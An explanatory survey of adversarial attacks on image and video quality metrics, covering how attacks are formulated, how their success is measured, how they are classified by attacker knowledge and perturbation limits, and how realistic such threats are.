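# Adversarial attacks on image quality metrics: attacker knowledge, perturbation limits and query-based methods

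## Image quality metrics and the problem of attacking them

An image quality metric is a program that scores how good an image looks, or how closely it resembles another image. Engineers use them to tune compression software, compare denoising and upscaling algorithms, and rank photographs, because asking people to rate every image is slow and expensive. An adversarial attack on a metric alters an image to change its score without changing people's opinion of it.

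People can gain by manipulating image and video quality scores. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, list cases where this already happens or easily could. Microsoft's Bing search engine uses image quality as one factor in ranking image results. The video encoder libaom has a setting that tunes its output to score higher on VMAF, a learned video quality metric, but can make the video look worse. In a 2021 comparison of video encoders, the leaders by VMAF differed from the leaders by viewers' ratings. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models*, imagine a platform that rates phone cameras from sample photos. Their attack lowered one photo's score from 8.52 to 0.25 on a ten-point scale and raised another's from 3.44 to 9.72, with changes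 to the photos that are hard to see.

### Two kinds of metric, and the human ratings behind them

A full-reference metric scores an image by comparing it with an original. The simplest in wide use is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). It starts from the mean squared error between the n pixel values of the original x and those of the other image y:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

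MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, which is 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a closer match. If every pixel value is off by 3, the MSE is 9 and the PSNR is 38.6 dB. Two identical images have an infinite PSNR. The location of the errors doesn't affect PSNR, so a blemish on a face lowers it as much as the same blemish in grass.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the luminance, contrast and structure of two images separately, which tracks human judgement better than a raw pixel difference (the formula is in the section on perturbation limits). LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, feeds both images through a deep neural network and measures the distance between the network's internal representations of them. Similar images have a high SSIM and a low LPIPS.

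A no-reference metric scores an image without comparing it to an original. Older ones such as BRISQUE use statistical regularities of natural photographs that distortion tends to disrupt. Most recent ones are neural networks that learn from human ratings. DBCNN, a frequent target in this literature, combines two networks, one for information about distortion and one for information about content. No-reference metrics have a wider range of uses than metrics that need an original, because a pristine original is unavailable in most practical settings. They are also easier to attack. PSNR falls when any pixel departs from the original, so an attacker who starts from the original cannot raise the score. A learned no-reference metric lacks this protection, and most of the research concerns metrics of this kind.

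Researchers judge both kinds against the mean opinion score (MOS), the average quality rating that human viewers gave an image. The usual test is the Spearman rank-order correlation, or SROCC. It puts N images in order twice, once by MOS and once by the metric's scores, and compares the two orders:

SROCC = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between image i's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means they are exactly reversed, and values near 0 mean there is little or no relation. Because the formula uses only ranks, a metric that runs from 0 to 1 can be compared with one that runs from 0 to 100. *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an SROCC of 0.95 for DBCNN on LIVE, a dataset of artificially distorted images, and 0.81 on CLIVE, a dataset of photographs with distortions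 from real cameras. Researchers often add the root mean squared error (RMSE) between scores and MOS, which depends on the size of the errors.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write f for the target metric, x for the original image and x′ for the attacked one. The attacker looks for the x′ that solves

maximise |f(x′) − f(x)| subject to D(x′, x) ≤ ε

The function D measures how far apart the two images are, and ε is the budget, the largest perturbation the attacker allows. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) states the problem in this form and explicitly assumes that people would give x′ the same rating as x as long as x′ stays within the budget. Everything that follows depends on this assumption, but researchers rarely collect new ratings to check it. Liu and colleagues instead chose their attack settings so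 that most attacked images had an SSIM above 0.9 with their originals.

One early study did ask people. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, showed fifteen viewers pairs of original and perturbed images, and kept a perturbed image only if viewers failed to tell it from the original 75% of the time. They had practical reasons for going to this trouble. No existing D matches human vision well, and two images at the same computed distance from x can differ drastically in quality. The right ε therefore changes from image to image. They also found that a standard solver tends to spend the whole budget, which works against keeping the change invisible. So they turned the limit into a penalty:

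maximise −D(x′, x) + λ · (f(x′) − MOS(x))²

A larger λ favours a bigger error in the score over a smaller perturbation. The experiment used 32 values of λ for each image, and results were admissible or not based on viewers' answers. This careful procedure limited the scale of the experiment, which started from twelve images.

Zhang and colleagues' formula also measures the error from the MOS instead of from f(x). If the metric already misjudges an image, part of the error attributed to the attack was there before the image was changed. They acknowledge this and allow f(x) to be used instead when the two are close. The choice of baseline matters even more when researchers report results.

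### Why this differs from attacking a classifier

Most attack methods in this field began as attacks on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "lorry". They are awkward to adapt to quality metrics, partly because a metric returns a number instead of a label. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the image crosses a boundary between classes. A metric has no such boundary, so it is unclear whether changing a score from 62 to 55 counts as a success. Some query methods address this by setting artificial score boundaries.

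The missing boundary also means that attackers can't rely on random noise. Yang and colleagues, in *Exploring Vulnerabilities*, added random Gaussian noise to images in 500 trials. The noise made a classifier err 92.6% of the time, but it moved the score of HyperIQA, a neural no-reference metric, by only 2.09 points out of 100 on average. They conclude that attacks on metrics need carefully designed perturbation directions. That seems right, but the test is a poor measure of robustness. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.15 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, which should be easy to see, so a good metric should have given the noisy images lower scores.

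An attack on a quality metric must also preserve more of the image than an attack on a classifier. An attack on a classifier can leave visible grain on a photograph of a cat, because the photograph still shows a cat. But visible grain reduces the photograph's quality, so a lower score from a quality metric is correct. Zhang and colleagues show this with an attack on BRISQUE that changed pixel values by at most 8 levels out of 255, a kind of limit common in work on classifiers. The content survived, but visible noise made the picture look worse. A visible perturbation therefore weakens the evidence from an attack that lowers scores, but if the attack raises scores, visible damage makes the metric's error larger.

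The attacker also has to choose whether to raise or lower the metric's score, whereas an attacker on a classifier with C classes can aim for any of C − 1 wrong labels. Antsiferova and colleagues only raise scores, because that is what people do when they game metrics in practice. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024) do the same, for the same reason, in *Guardians of Image Quality*, a benchmark of defences. Others push each image's score towards the far end of the scale. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEGA*, lower any score above 50 on a 0–100 scale and raise the rest, and Ran and colleagues use a similar midpoint rule in their "bi-directional loss". Zhang and colleagues found that the scores of poor images are easier to raise and those of good images easier to lower. This fits the limits of the scale, since an image at 90 can gain only 10 points but can lose 90.

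The choice affects both the size of the effect and how the images rank. Raising every score tends to shift all the scores together, whereas the midpoint rule pushes the scores of good images below those of bad ones.

### What the success measures count

Because image quality metrics have no class boundary for an attack to cross, researchers report averages over a set of images. These averages can diverge widely, as in an invented example with five images and a metric that ranges from 0 to 100. One attack raises every score by 20. Another also changes every score by 20, but lowers the scores of images above 50.

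| Image | MOS | Score before | Every score +20 | Midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | 42 | 42 |
| B | 45 | 38 | 58 | 58 |
| C | 40 | 47 | 67 | 67 |
| D | 70 | 66 | 86 | 46 |
| E | 80 | 74 | 94 | 54 |

Before any attack, the metric is decent. Its RMSE against the MOS is 5.5, and its SROCC is 0.9 because it swaps B and C relative to the human ratings. The uniform rise increases the RMSE to 19.2, a serious error, but doesn't change the order of the images, so the SROCC is still 0.9. Anyone who uses the metric to pick the best of the five images still gets the same answer.

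| Measure | Every score +20 | Midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change, with sign | +20 | +4 |
| Mean change, ignoring sign | 20 | 20 |
| Change as a share of the metric's range | 20% | 20% |
| Change as a share of the largest possible | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| R score (base-10 logarithm) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| SROCC with scores before the attack | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| SROCC with MOS | 0.9 | 0.1 |

**Absolute gain** is the average change in score, but it is calculated in two ways. Antsiferova and colleagues average the signed change, f(x′) − f(x), while *Beyond Score Changes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) averages its absolute value, |f(x′) − f(x)|. Rises and falls cancel in the signed average, so the midpoint attack in the example has a gain of 4 points instead of 20.

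In the benchmark by Antsiferova and colleagues, MANIQA looks the most robust of fifteen metrics, with an average absolute gain of 0.104 on a scale where scores before the attack run from 0 to 1. The next best, NIMA, has 0.170. But some of the attacks lowered MANIQA's scores when they were meant to raise them, and those falls reduce its average gain. The benchmark also reports the Wasserstein distance between the scores before and after the attacks, which counts shifts in either direction. On that measure MANIQA no longer leads, with 0.175 to NIMA's 0.170.

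Metrics with different scales can be compared by expressing the change in score as a percentage of each metric's range. Gushchin and colleagues do this with the absolute change, measured after a defence has processed the attacked image, so their figure reflects both the attack and the defence. They define the range as the largest gap between the scores of any two possible images. Nobody can search all possible images, so the range has to be estimated, and any error in the estimate affects the percentage. The range of scores for ordinary images can be a poor estimate. FPR, the weakest metric in the benchmark by Antsiferova and colleagues, has an absolute gain of 2.591, which means that attacks pushed its scores far outside the interval that unattacked images occupy.

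Ran and colleagues instead divide the change in an image's score by the largest change possible for that image. An image scoring 74 can fall by 74 or rise by 26, so a change of 20 counts as 20/74. This corrects for the starting score, but when an attack only raises scores, the divisor can still be the room to fall.

Neither form of share measures how much a given change in score disturbs the ranking. In *Beyond Score Changes*, Yang and colleagues attacked 232 test images with a method designed to upset their order. The average image moved 110 places in both DBCNN's ranking and MANIQA's, and a complete reversal would give 116. Yet DBCNN's scores changed by 67 points on average and MANIQA's by only 30. MANIQA's scores after the attack stayed between 5 and 60, and in such a narrow band a smaller change is enough to move an image past its neighbours.

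**The R robustness score** comes from Zhang and colleagues:

R = (1/S) · Σ log( max{β₁ − f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ) − β₂} / |f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)| )

S is the number of images, and β₁ and β₂ are the top and bottom of the scale. The fraction is the largest possible change divided by the actual change, so a high R means a stable metric. With base-10 logarithms, R is 0 if the attack changes every score by the largest possible amount, and 1 if it changes every score by a tenth of that amount.

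Because R averages logarithms, images whose scores barely move weigh heavily. Suppose an attack shifts one image's score the whole way and a second image's score by a ten-thousandth of the way. The logarithms are 0 and 4, so R is 2. An attack that shifts both scores by a hundredth of the way also gives 2, although the first attack ruined one of the two scores and the second achieved almost nothing. An effect like this probably explains why the ranking of metrics changes with the measure. In the benchmark by Antsiferova and colleagues, META-IQA has the highest R, 1.168, but its absolute gain is more than twice MANIQA's.

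Zhang and colleagues caution that R does not include the MOS, so a stable metric can still be inaccurate. For example, a metric that gave every image a score of 50 would have an infinite R.

R values from different papers should also be compared with care, because the formulas can differ. Antsiferova and colleagues replace the first term of the numerator, β₁ − f(x), with β₁ − f(x′), which uses the attacked score. For an image whose score rises from 0.2 to 0.9 on a 0–1 scale, the original formula gives 0.06 and theirs gives −0.54.

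**SROCC after the attack** measures damage to the order of the scores, which the other measures miss, but it doesn't capture what they do. The two attacks in the example have the same average size, the same shares and the same R. Their signed means differ only because rises and falls cancel in one of them. The SROCC shows that the uniform rise left the order intact and the midpoint rule scrambled it. The measures also disagree in published results. In *Exploring Vulnerabilities*, Yang and colleagues compare their query attack with an older attack that prepares images on a substitute network, both aimed at the metric SFA on the CLIVE photographs. The older attack is stronger by average error against the MOS (22.3 points to 16.5) and by R (0.495 to 0.887, where lower means a stronger attack). But the query attack damages the order more, leaving an SROCC of 0.34 compared with 0.60 for the older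 attack.

Which attack is stronger depends on how the score is used. Getting a photo past a fixed quality threshold takes a large change in its score, while a search engine that sorts results by score can be harmed by attacks that change their order. When a metric compares two images against an original, an attack can also be judged by whether it flips which image the metric ranks as closer.

### SROCC against what?

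SROCC measures the rank correlation between two lists of scores. One list is the metric's scores after the attack, but papers differ in the other. Ran and colleagues, Gushchin and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues in both of their papers use the MOS, while others use the same metric's scores before the attack. Both results are called SROCC, but they cannot be compared with each other.

Liu and colleagues, in their paper on defence, print the two side by side for the same attacks on the same images. These are their figures for DBCNN without any defence:

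| Attack on DBCNN | SROCC with MOS | SROCC with scores before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.866 | 1 (by definition) |
| Images prepared on a substitute network | 0.863 | 0.978 |
| One fixed pattern added to every image | 0.705 | 0.836 |
| Single step along the metric's gradient | −0.318 | −0.333 |

Both figures describe the same attack, but a reader who found 0.836 in one paper and 0.705 in another would think the second attack was stronger. Before an attack, correlation with the metric's earlier scores is 1, while correlation with the MOS depends on the metric's accuracy. An SROCC with MOS of 0.863 is therefore a large drop for a metric that began at 0.97 but a trivial one for DBCNN here. For the strongest attack, the two conventions give similar values.

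Zhang and colleagues use a third convention, pooling the twelve originals with their twelve attacked versions and correlating all 24 scores with the MOS. A uniform rise in the attacked images' scores does affect this correlation, because attacked and unattacked images are ranked together. Pooling the five-image example lowers the SROCC from 0.90 to 0.79, even though the order within each group stays the same.

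The choice of baseline can also make RMSE misleading. Liu and colleagues observe that, under the fixed-pattern attack, HyperIQA does better than MANIQA by RMSE (17.8 versus 23.1) but worse by SROCC (0.736 versus 0.773), and they take this as a sign that robustness depends on the measure. However, both measures here compare the attacked scores with the MOS, and the attack actually lowered MANIQA's RMSE from 26.1 to 23.1. When the attacked scores are compared with the scores before the attack, MANIQA is more robust than HyperIQA by both RMSE (5.8 versus 10.6) and SROCC (0.923 versus 0.825).

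## Classifying attacks by the attacker's knowledge and the changes allowed

Researchers classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the target metric and what changes the attacker may make to the image, because both affect how easily the attacker can change the metric's score. This is easier for an attacker who has the metric's code than for one who can only submit images and read the results. It is also easier if the attacker may recolour the whole image instead of changing each pixel value by only a level or two.

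### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack uses the target metric's structure and learned weights. Attackers mostly use them to compute the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score changes as each pixel value changes. A colour image of 512 × 384 pixels has 589,824 pixel values. If the metric is a neural network, an attacker can compute the gradient for all of them in one backward pass.

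A black-box attack doesn't use the target metric's internals. The attacker can query the target by submitting an image and reading the score, or can attack a source metric and hope that the result also fools the target. Queries can substitute for the gradient, but measuring it one pixel value at a time would take more than half a million queries for the image above, so query attacks use methods that need fewer.

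Definitions of white-box and black-box attacks differ on borderline cases. Yang and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with access to every detail of the target, while Gushchin and colleagues define white-box attacks by their use of the gradient. An attacker who has a metric's full code but only runs it and reads the scores is therefore white-box under the first definition but not the second. Ran and colleagues describe a black-box attacker as someone who may only query the target, yet they also count transfer attacks as black-box, even though a pure transfer attack needs no queries. Defining a black-box attack as one that does not use the target's internals covers all these cases.

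### What the attacker may change

Gushchin and colleagues call an attack restricted if a norm bounds its perturbation, and unrestricted otherwise. A norm measures the size of the perturbation δ = x′ − x. The most common choice here is l∞, the largest change to any single pixel value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Researchers also use l0, which counts the changed pixels. It isn't strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one.

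Unrestricted attacks include recolouring an image or bending its shapes. These changes can be large and plainly visible yet still look natural. The name is a little misleading, because an attack with no norm limit may still be limited in another way.

PSNR and SSIM both serve as limits, and they fall on different sides of the definition. PSNR depends only on the mean squared error, so a minimum PSNR of P decibels is the same condition as a maximum on the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation:

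‖δ‖₂ ≤ MAX · √n · 10^(−P/20)

A PSNR limit is an L2 norm limit expressed in decibels. An SSIM limit cannot be converted to a norm limit, because two perturbations with the same L2 norm can give very different SSIM values.

### Fourteen attacks in one benchmark

The table below follows the 2024 preprint of the defence benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues, which gives both properties for every attack. The version published in 2025 at ICML, a machine learning conference, also has 14 attacks, but the attacks or their labels may have changed. It has 30 defences, up from 25, and nine target metrics, up from seven. The two added metrics are CLIP-IQA+ and TOPIQ, according to the project page.

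Two of the attacks are named after their inventors, one after Korhonen and You and the other after Zhang and colleagues. "Step size" is how far the attack moves at each iteration.

| Attack | Type | Listed limit | Setting varied for strength | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | White-box | l∞ | Step size | Takes repeated steps along the gradient |
| Optimised-UAP | White-box | l∞ | Amplitude | Adds one universal perturbation, trained with gradients |
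| Korhonen and You | White-box | l∞ | Step size | Concentrates gradient steps in textured regions |
| Zhang and colleagues | White-box | l∞ | Step size | Follows the gradient while preserving a full-reference score (DISTS) |
| MADC | White-box | l∞ | Step size | Follows the gradient while holding the MSE steady |
| cAdv | White-box | SSIM | Step size | Recolours the image |
| SSAH | White-box | l∞ | Step size | Follows the gradient while minimising a high-frequency distance |
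| stAdv | White-box | l∞ | Step size | Moves pixels along a flow field |
| FACPA | White-box | l∞ | Amplitude | Generates the perturbation with a trained network |
| NES | Black-box | l∞ | ε | Estimates the gradient from queries |
| Parsimonious | Black-box | PSNR | ε | Searches a discrete set of perturbations |
| One Pixel | Black-box | l0 | Number of pixels | Alters a fixed number of pixels |
| Square | Black-box | l∞ | ε | Tries square-shaped changes at random |
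| Patch-RS | Black-box | PSNR | ε | Searches at random for a patch |

Of the 14 attacks in the benchmark, nine are white-box and five are black-box. Ten have an l∞ limit, two a PSNR limit, one an l0 limit and one an SSIM limit. All five black-box attacks are query-based, so the benchmark includes no transfer attacks. None of the five recolours or bends the image, so it is hard to tell from this benchmark how well such changes would work without access to the metric's gradient.

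The listed limit is also a poor guide to how large each perturbation was. Gushchin and colleagues ran every attack at weak, medium and strong settings, and for seven of the nine white-box attacks they did this by varying the step size. Two attacks with the same l∞ label can therefore change an image by quite different amounts.

### Where the labels depend on the run

A universal perturbation is trained with the metric's gradient, but anyone can then add it to an image without querying the metric or having any other access to it. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2022), in *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, used 10,000 photographs and the gradient of the metric's score to train one pattern of 256 × 256 pixels for each of seven metrics. For full-HD video, they tiled the pattern across each frame and added it. The white-box label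 in the table describes the person who trained the pattern. A merchant could download the pattern and add it to product photos without knowing anything about the metric.

This split makes the attack practical. On the metric PaQ-2-PiQ, the universal perturbation achieved on average 70% of the score gain of a gradient attack run separately on each image, in 0.1% of the time. Shumitskaya and colleagues argue that slow attacks are unlikely to be included in video compression software, whereas adding a fixed pattern takes almost no time.

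Transfer attacks use metrics whose internals the attacker knows to attack another metric without using its internals. In *SEGA*, Liu and colleagues perturb an image using gradients computed on several source metrics, then use it against a different target metric. The attack is white-box on the sources and black-box on the target, and by convention it is classified as black-box because the label depends on the target. The attacker must still query the target for each original image's score, because SEGA uses the midpoint rule to decide whether to raise or lower it. An attacker who only wanted to raise scores could skip that query.

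Yang and colleagues describe the attack by Korhonen and You as black-box, because the pair created adversarial images using a substitute network and then tested them on other metrics. But Gushchin and colleagues list it as white-box.

Defences also make it harder to classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In the non-adaptive half of their benchmark, Gushchin and colleagues prepare images against the undefended metric, then apply a defence, such as mirroring the image, before scoring. In the adaptive half, the attacker can also compute gradients through the defence. A gradient attack counts as white-box in both halves, even though the attacker in the non-adaptive half is unaware of the defence.

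Classifying attacks by the changes allowed is similarly difficult for stAdv, which moves pixels instead of altering their values directly. Shifting a sharp border between black and white by one pixel changes some pixel values by 255, the largest change possible, but a viewer would hardly notice. In a clear sky, pixels can move a long way without changing any value by much. If the listed l∞ limit applies to the finished image, it allows movement mainly in areas with little detail, and the attack loses much of what makes it different from added noise.

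The title of the paper that introduced the recolouring attack cAdv includes the word "unrestricted". Gushchin and colleagues also call cAdv an unrestricted attack, but they list it with an SSIM limit. This is consistent with their definition because SSIM isn't a norm, but a reader who takes "unrestricted" to mean "without limits" would misjudge the experiment.

Even the kind of norm given for an attack can change between studies, as it does for MADC. Antsiferova and colleagues ran MADC with the MSE held fixed by correcting the image after each gradient step, which amounts to a PSNR limit. Gushchin and colleagues describe the same use of the MSE but list the limit as l∞. The table also lists the attack by Zhang and colleagues under l∞, although they originally used a penalty on visible differences instead of a hard limit.

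Some limits vary within a single image. Yang and colleagues give every pixel value its own threshold mᵢ, an estimate of the just noticeable difference at that point, and require |δᵢ| < mᵢ everywhere. This looks like a departure from norms, but dividing each change by its threshold turns the condition into

max (|δᵢ| / mᵢ) < 1

which is an l∞ limit with weights. The attack is restricted, with a budget that is generous in some places and tight in others.

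Classifications by attacker knowledge and by allowed changes apply to a particular run of an attack rather than to its algorithm. A useful description names the target metric, any source metric whose gradient the attacker used, the number of queries, and the perturbation limit and how it is measured. The number of queries is needed because an attack labelled "black-box" may query the target 10,000 times or not at all.

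### Are black-box attacks the realistic threat?

Papers that propose black-box attacks usually justify them as more realistic. Ran and colleagues call white-box attacks "very impractical" because an attacker can rarely get complete information about a metric in real life. Yang and colleagues make the same case more mildly, as does *SEGA*. But a query attack is realistic only if the owner hides the metric's internals, returns precise scores, and answers thousands of queries about almost identical images.

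A company may plausibly keep its metric's internals hidden, but most metrics used in research are public. Antsiferova and colleagues took all fifteen metrics in their benchmark, including the weights, from the developers' repositories and changed little beyond the interfaces. Ran and colleagues tested their loss function in a white-box attack on UNIQUE, a published no-reference metric, before using that function in the black-box attack.

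An attacker who has a metric's weights can't always compute a usable gradient. Antsiferova and colleagues had to patch the code of some metrics before they could compute one. A method designed for black-box attacks can therefore help someone with full access to a metric. Queries to a private copy use only computing time, and nobody else sees them.

Some query-based attacks also need precise scores. The attack by Yang and colleagues first looks for a change to the image that moves the score 2% of the way to the end of the rating scale. On a scale that ends at 100, an image scored at 40 would have to reach 41.2. Ran and colleagues' method tries a random change and keeps it only if the score moves in the desired direction. A website that displays scores as one to five stars would hide most of these small improvements, leaving the search with little information to guide it.

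Search engines reveal even less. Deng and Chen (2015), in *Image quality analysis for searches*, a patent assigned to the e-commerce company Alibaba, describe a system that computes a quality score for each product image, possibly at upload, and later uses it to rank or filter search results. A merchant would see only the product's position in the results, or only whether it appears. The position can also depend on factors other than image quality, so a rise of two places might have nothing to do with the latest change to the photo. However, the patent also allows the user's own device to calculate the score. The merchant would then have the model at hand, and we could no longer assume that its internals are hidden.

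The number of queries is a further obstacle. Liu and colleagues report in *SEGA* that the query attacks by Yang and colleagues and by Ran and colleagues each need nearly 10,000 queries per image. At one query per second, that takes almost three hours, and the metric's owner could cap the number of submissions or notice a long run of near-copies. Even in the laboratory, Gushchin and colleagues tested black-box attacks on only 50 images, compared with 1,000 in their main experiments, because these attacks require so much computation.

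These conditions also tend to conflict. An owner who carefully hides a metric also has reasons to round its scores and limit queries. If the owner publishes everything, the attacker needs a query attack only when the gradient is unusable. A paid scoring service that returns decimal scores and charges by the image might satisfy all three conditions, and the argument is sound for such a service. Against a private metric that gives little feedback, a transfer attack seems the more natural choice because it needs few or no queries, but its perturbations often fail to carry over from one metric to another.

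The realism argument is thus strongest for private services and weakest for published metrics, which are the targets in the clearest real cases of people optimising for a score.

### Documented uses and conjecture

Video encoders provide the best-documented case. Antsiferova and colleagues report that the encoding technology LCEVC, like libaom, has a mode that optimises its output for VMAF. Encoder developers can build such modes because VMAF is published software that anyone can run. The libaom option raises the score with sharpening filters, without a gradient attack on individual frames or a norm limit of the kind in the table. This makes it hard to classify by the changes allowed. It is also hard to classify by the attacker's knowledge, because the developers have full access to the metric, but someone who had only observed that VMAF rewards sharpening could have devised the same method.

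It is less clear whether this counts as cheating. Gushchin and colleagues present the option as an example of developers inflating the apparent quality of their algorithms. Antsiferova and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, write that such tuning was meant to improve the picture. The sources document the options and their effect on scores, but not an intention to deceive.

Benchmarks of image and video processing are in principle easy to attack, because competitors often know the metric in advance and can run it themselves as many times as they like. They can even train a network to maximise the score. Such training can cause problems even when nobody intends to cheat. Gushchin and colleagues note that super-resolution networks, which enlarge images, can produce visible artefacts when developers include a quality metric in the training objective. Antsiferova and colleagues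 point out that LPIPS remains the main metric in some super-resolution comparisons, although researchers have shown that it is vulnerable.

Shumitskaya and colleagues tested whether their universal perturbations could be used to cheat in a video comparison. They added the perturbations to 20 full-HD videos, then compressed the videos at four bitrates. Four of the seven metrics were vulnerable, including MDTVSFA, which had the highest correlation with human ratings (0.94) in one established benchmark.

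That experiment shows that cheating is feasible, but it doesn't show that a competitor has done it. The mismatch between VMAF and viewers' ratings in the 2021 encoder comparison is only weak evidence that one did. VMAF agrees imperfectly with viewers, so the two rankings could have different leaders even if nobody had tuned for the metric.

Image search is known to use quality scores, but there are no documented cases of anyone manipulating them there. Bing's *Assessing Image Quality*, a post from the company's search team, describes models that select the best images using signals such as the size and position of objects, colour contrast and the presence of faces. The post is more than a decade old and mentions no attacks. Antsiferova and colleagues also cite a 2020 research competition on "quality camouflage" for social images, which produced a variety of ways to fool quality estimators.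 Fooling an estimator in a competition doesn't show that the same methods would move an image up a search engine's results, where quality is one signal among many.

The benchmark's team has described the danger with different degrees of certainty. Antsiferova and colleagues write that people already exploit the ability to manipulate scores in real life. In a summary for general readers, Gushchin and colleagues say that manipulation is dangerous if websites or benchmarks start trusting these ratings. The stronger statement is fair for VMAF tuning, if "exploit" includes optimisation without deceit, but the conditional one suits image search better.

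Other harms are conjecture. In their paper on defence, Liu and colleagues suggest that attacks could give low-quality advertising images high scores. To exploit the camera-review platform that Ran and colleagues imagine, an attacker would have to fool the metric and also replace the photos before the platform scores them. A reviewer could prevent this by taking the test photos and running the metric on them directly.

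## Limits on the perturbation: l-infinity, l0, PSNR and SSIM

An attack often produces larger changes than its limit allows, so the image must be adjusted to meet the limit. For l∞, l0 and PSNR, a simple formula gives the adjustment. SSIM has no such formula, so attackers use a penalty or a search. The choice of limit also affects the kind of distortion an attack can introduce, because a perturbation that violates one limit may be well within another.

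### l∞: one bound for every pixel value

An l∞ limit of ε allows each pixel value to change by at most ε. With ε = 8, a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, regardless of its neighbours. The allowed images form a box around the original, with one dimension for each pixel value.

An attack stays inside the box by clipping each change:

δᵢ ← min(max(δᵢ, −ε), ε)

If the limit is 8, a proposed change of +12 becomes +8, while a change of −5 stays the same. The result is the allowed image closest to the proposed one, because each pixel value has its own range. The attack then clips the pixel values themselves to the range from 0 to 255. If the original value is 250, a change of +8 becomes +5. This second clip can only shrink a change, so it can't break the limit.

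Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, clip the perturbation to ε = 0.03 after every gradient step. They scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so this limit is about 3.8 levels out of 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be 7.7 levels. Other attacks stay within the l-infinity limit by design. For example, Ran and colleagues only try changes of +3 or −3 levels, so they only need to clip the result to the valid pixel range.

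### l0: a bound on the number of changed pixels

An l0 limit of k allows any image that differs from the original in at most k pixels, however large the differences. A colour pixel usually counts once, even if all three of its channels change.

To get back inside this limit, an attack measures the size of each pixel's change across the three channels, √(δ_R² + δ_G² + δ_B²), then keeps the k largest changes and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the proposed changes to four pixels have sizes 30, 12, 9 and 5, and k is 2. Keeping the changes of 30 and 12 gives an image at a distance of √(9² + 5²) ≈ 10.3 from the proposal. Keeping any other pair would discard a larger change and increase the distance.

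The set of images allowed by an l0 limit isn't convex, unlike the l-infinity box. If two images each differ from the original in one pixel, but not the same pixel, the image halfway between them differs in two. An l0 limit is also awkward for gradient attacks, because a step that changes every pixel slightly loses almost all its effect when only k changes are kept. One-pixel attacks therefore tend to search directly over positions and colours, which keeps them within the limit without correction. In a 512 × 384 image, there are 196,608 pixels to choose from when k is 1, and about 19 billion pairs when k is 2.

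### A PSNR floor is an l2 limit in decibels

The l2 limit that matches a PSNR floor of P decibels follows directly from the definition of PSNR:

10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE) ≥ P

MSE ≤ MAX² · 10^(−P/10)

Σ δᵢ² ≤ n · MAX² · 10^(−P/10)

‖δ‖₂ ≤ MAX · √n · 10^(−P/20)

Each line is equivalent to the one before it, so the allowed images form a ball around the original. A 512 × 384 colour image has 589,824 pixel values, whose square root is exactly 768. For a PSNR floor of P dB, the radius of the ball is therefore 255 × 768 × 10^(−P/20), which is 1,958 at 40 dB and 6,193 at 30 dB.

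If a perturbation is longer than the radius r, the attack rescales it:

δ ← δ · r / ‖δ‖₂

Rescaling shrinks every change by the same factor, so the pattern stays the same. Noise of ±8 levels on every pixel value has a length of 8 × 768 = 6,144. Rescaling it to meet a PSNR floor of 40 dB reduces it to ±2.55. Image files store whole numbers, so the changes must be rounded. Rounding them all to ±3 would lower the PSNR to 38.6 dB, below the floor, but rounding half to ±3 and half to ±2 gives 40.0 dB.

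### Two perturbations of the same image

Suppose one attack changes every value in the 512 × 384 image by +8 or −8, and another changes a single pixel from black to white, a change of 255 in all three channels.

| Measure | ±8 on every value | One pixel, black to white |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 8 | 255 |
| l0 (pixels changed) | 196,608 | 1 |
| l2 | 6,144 | 442 |
| MSE | 64 | 0.33 |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 52.9 dB |

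The single-pixel change is the largest possible perturbation under l∞, but its PSNR is almost 23 dB higher than that of the noise. An l∞ limit of 8 therefore allows the noise but not the single-pixel change, and a PSNR floor of 40 dB does the reverse.

An l∞ limit implies a PSNR floor. If no value changes by more than ε, the MSE is at most ε², so the PSNR is at least 20 · log₁₀(255/ε). The changes of ±3 that Ran and colleagues use therefore guarantee at least 38.6 dB. But a PSNR floor only weakly limits l∞. For an image of this size, any floor below 57.7 dB lets a single pixel value change by the full 255, and a floor of 30 dB allows an easily visible change, such as a square of 14 × 14 pixels turning from black to white.

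The PSNR of a local change also depends on image size. On a 64 × 64 image, changing one pixel from black to white gives 36.1 dB instead of 52.9 dB. Ghildyal and Liu ran their one-pixel attack on images of that size and considered a single changed pixel suitably imperceptible. That is doubtful for a white dot in a dark area, which can stand out like a faulty pixel on a screen.

### SSIM depends on the image underneath

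SSIM compares two images through the statistics of small patches. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, multiply separate comparisons of luminance, contrast and structure, which simplify to

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

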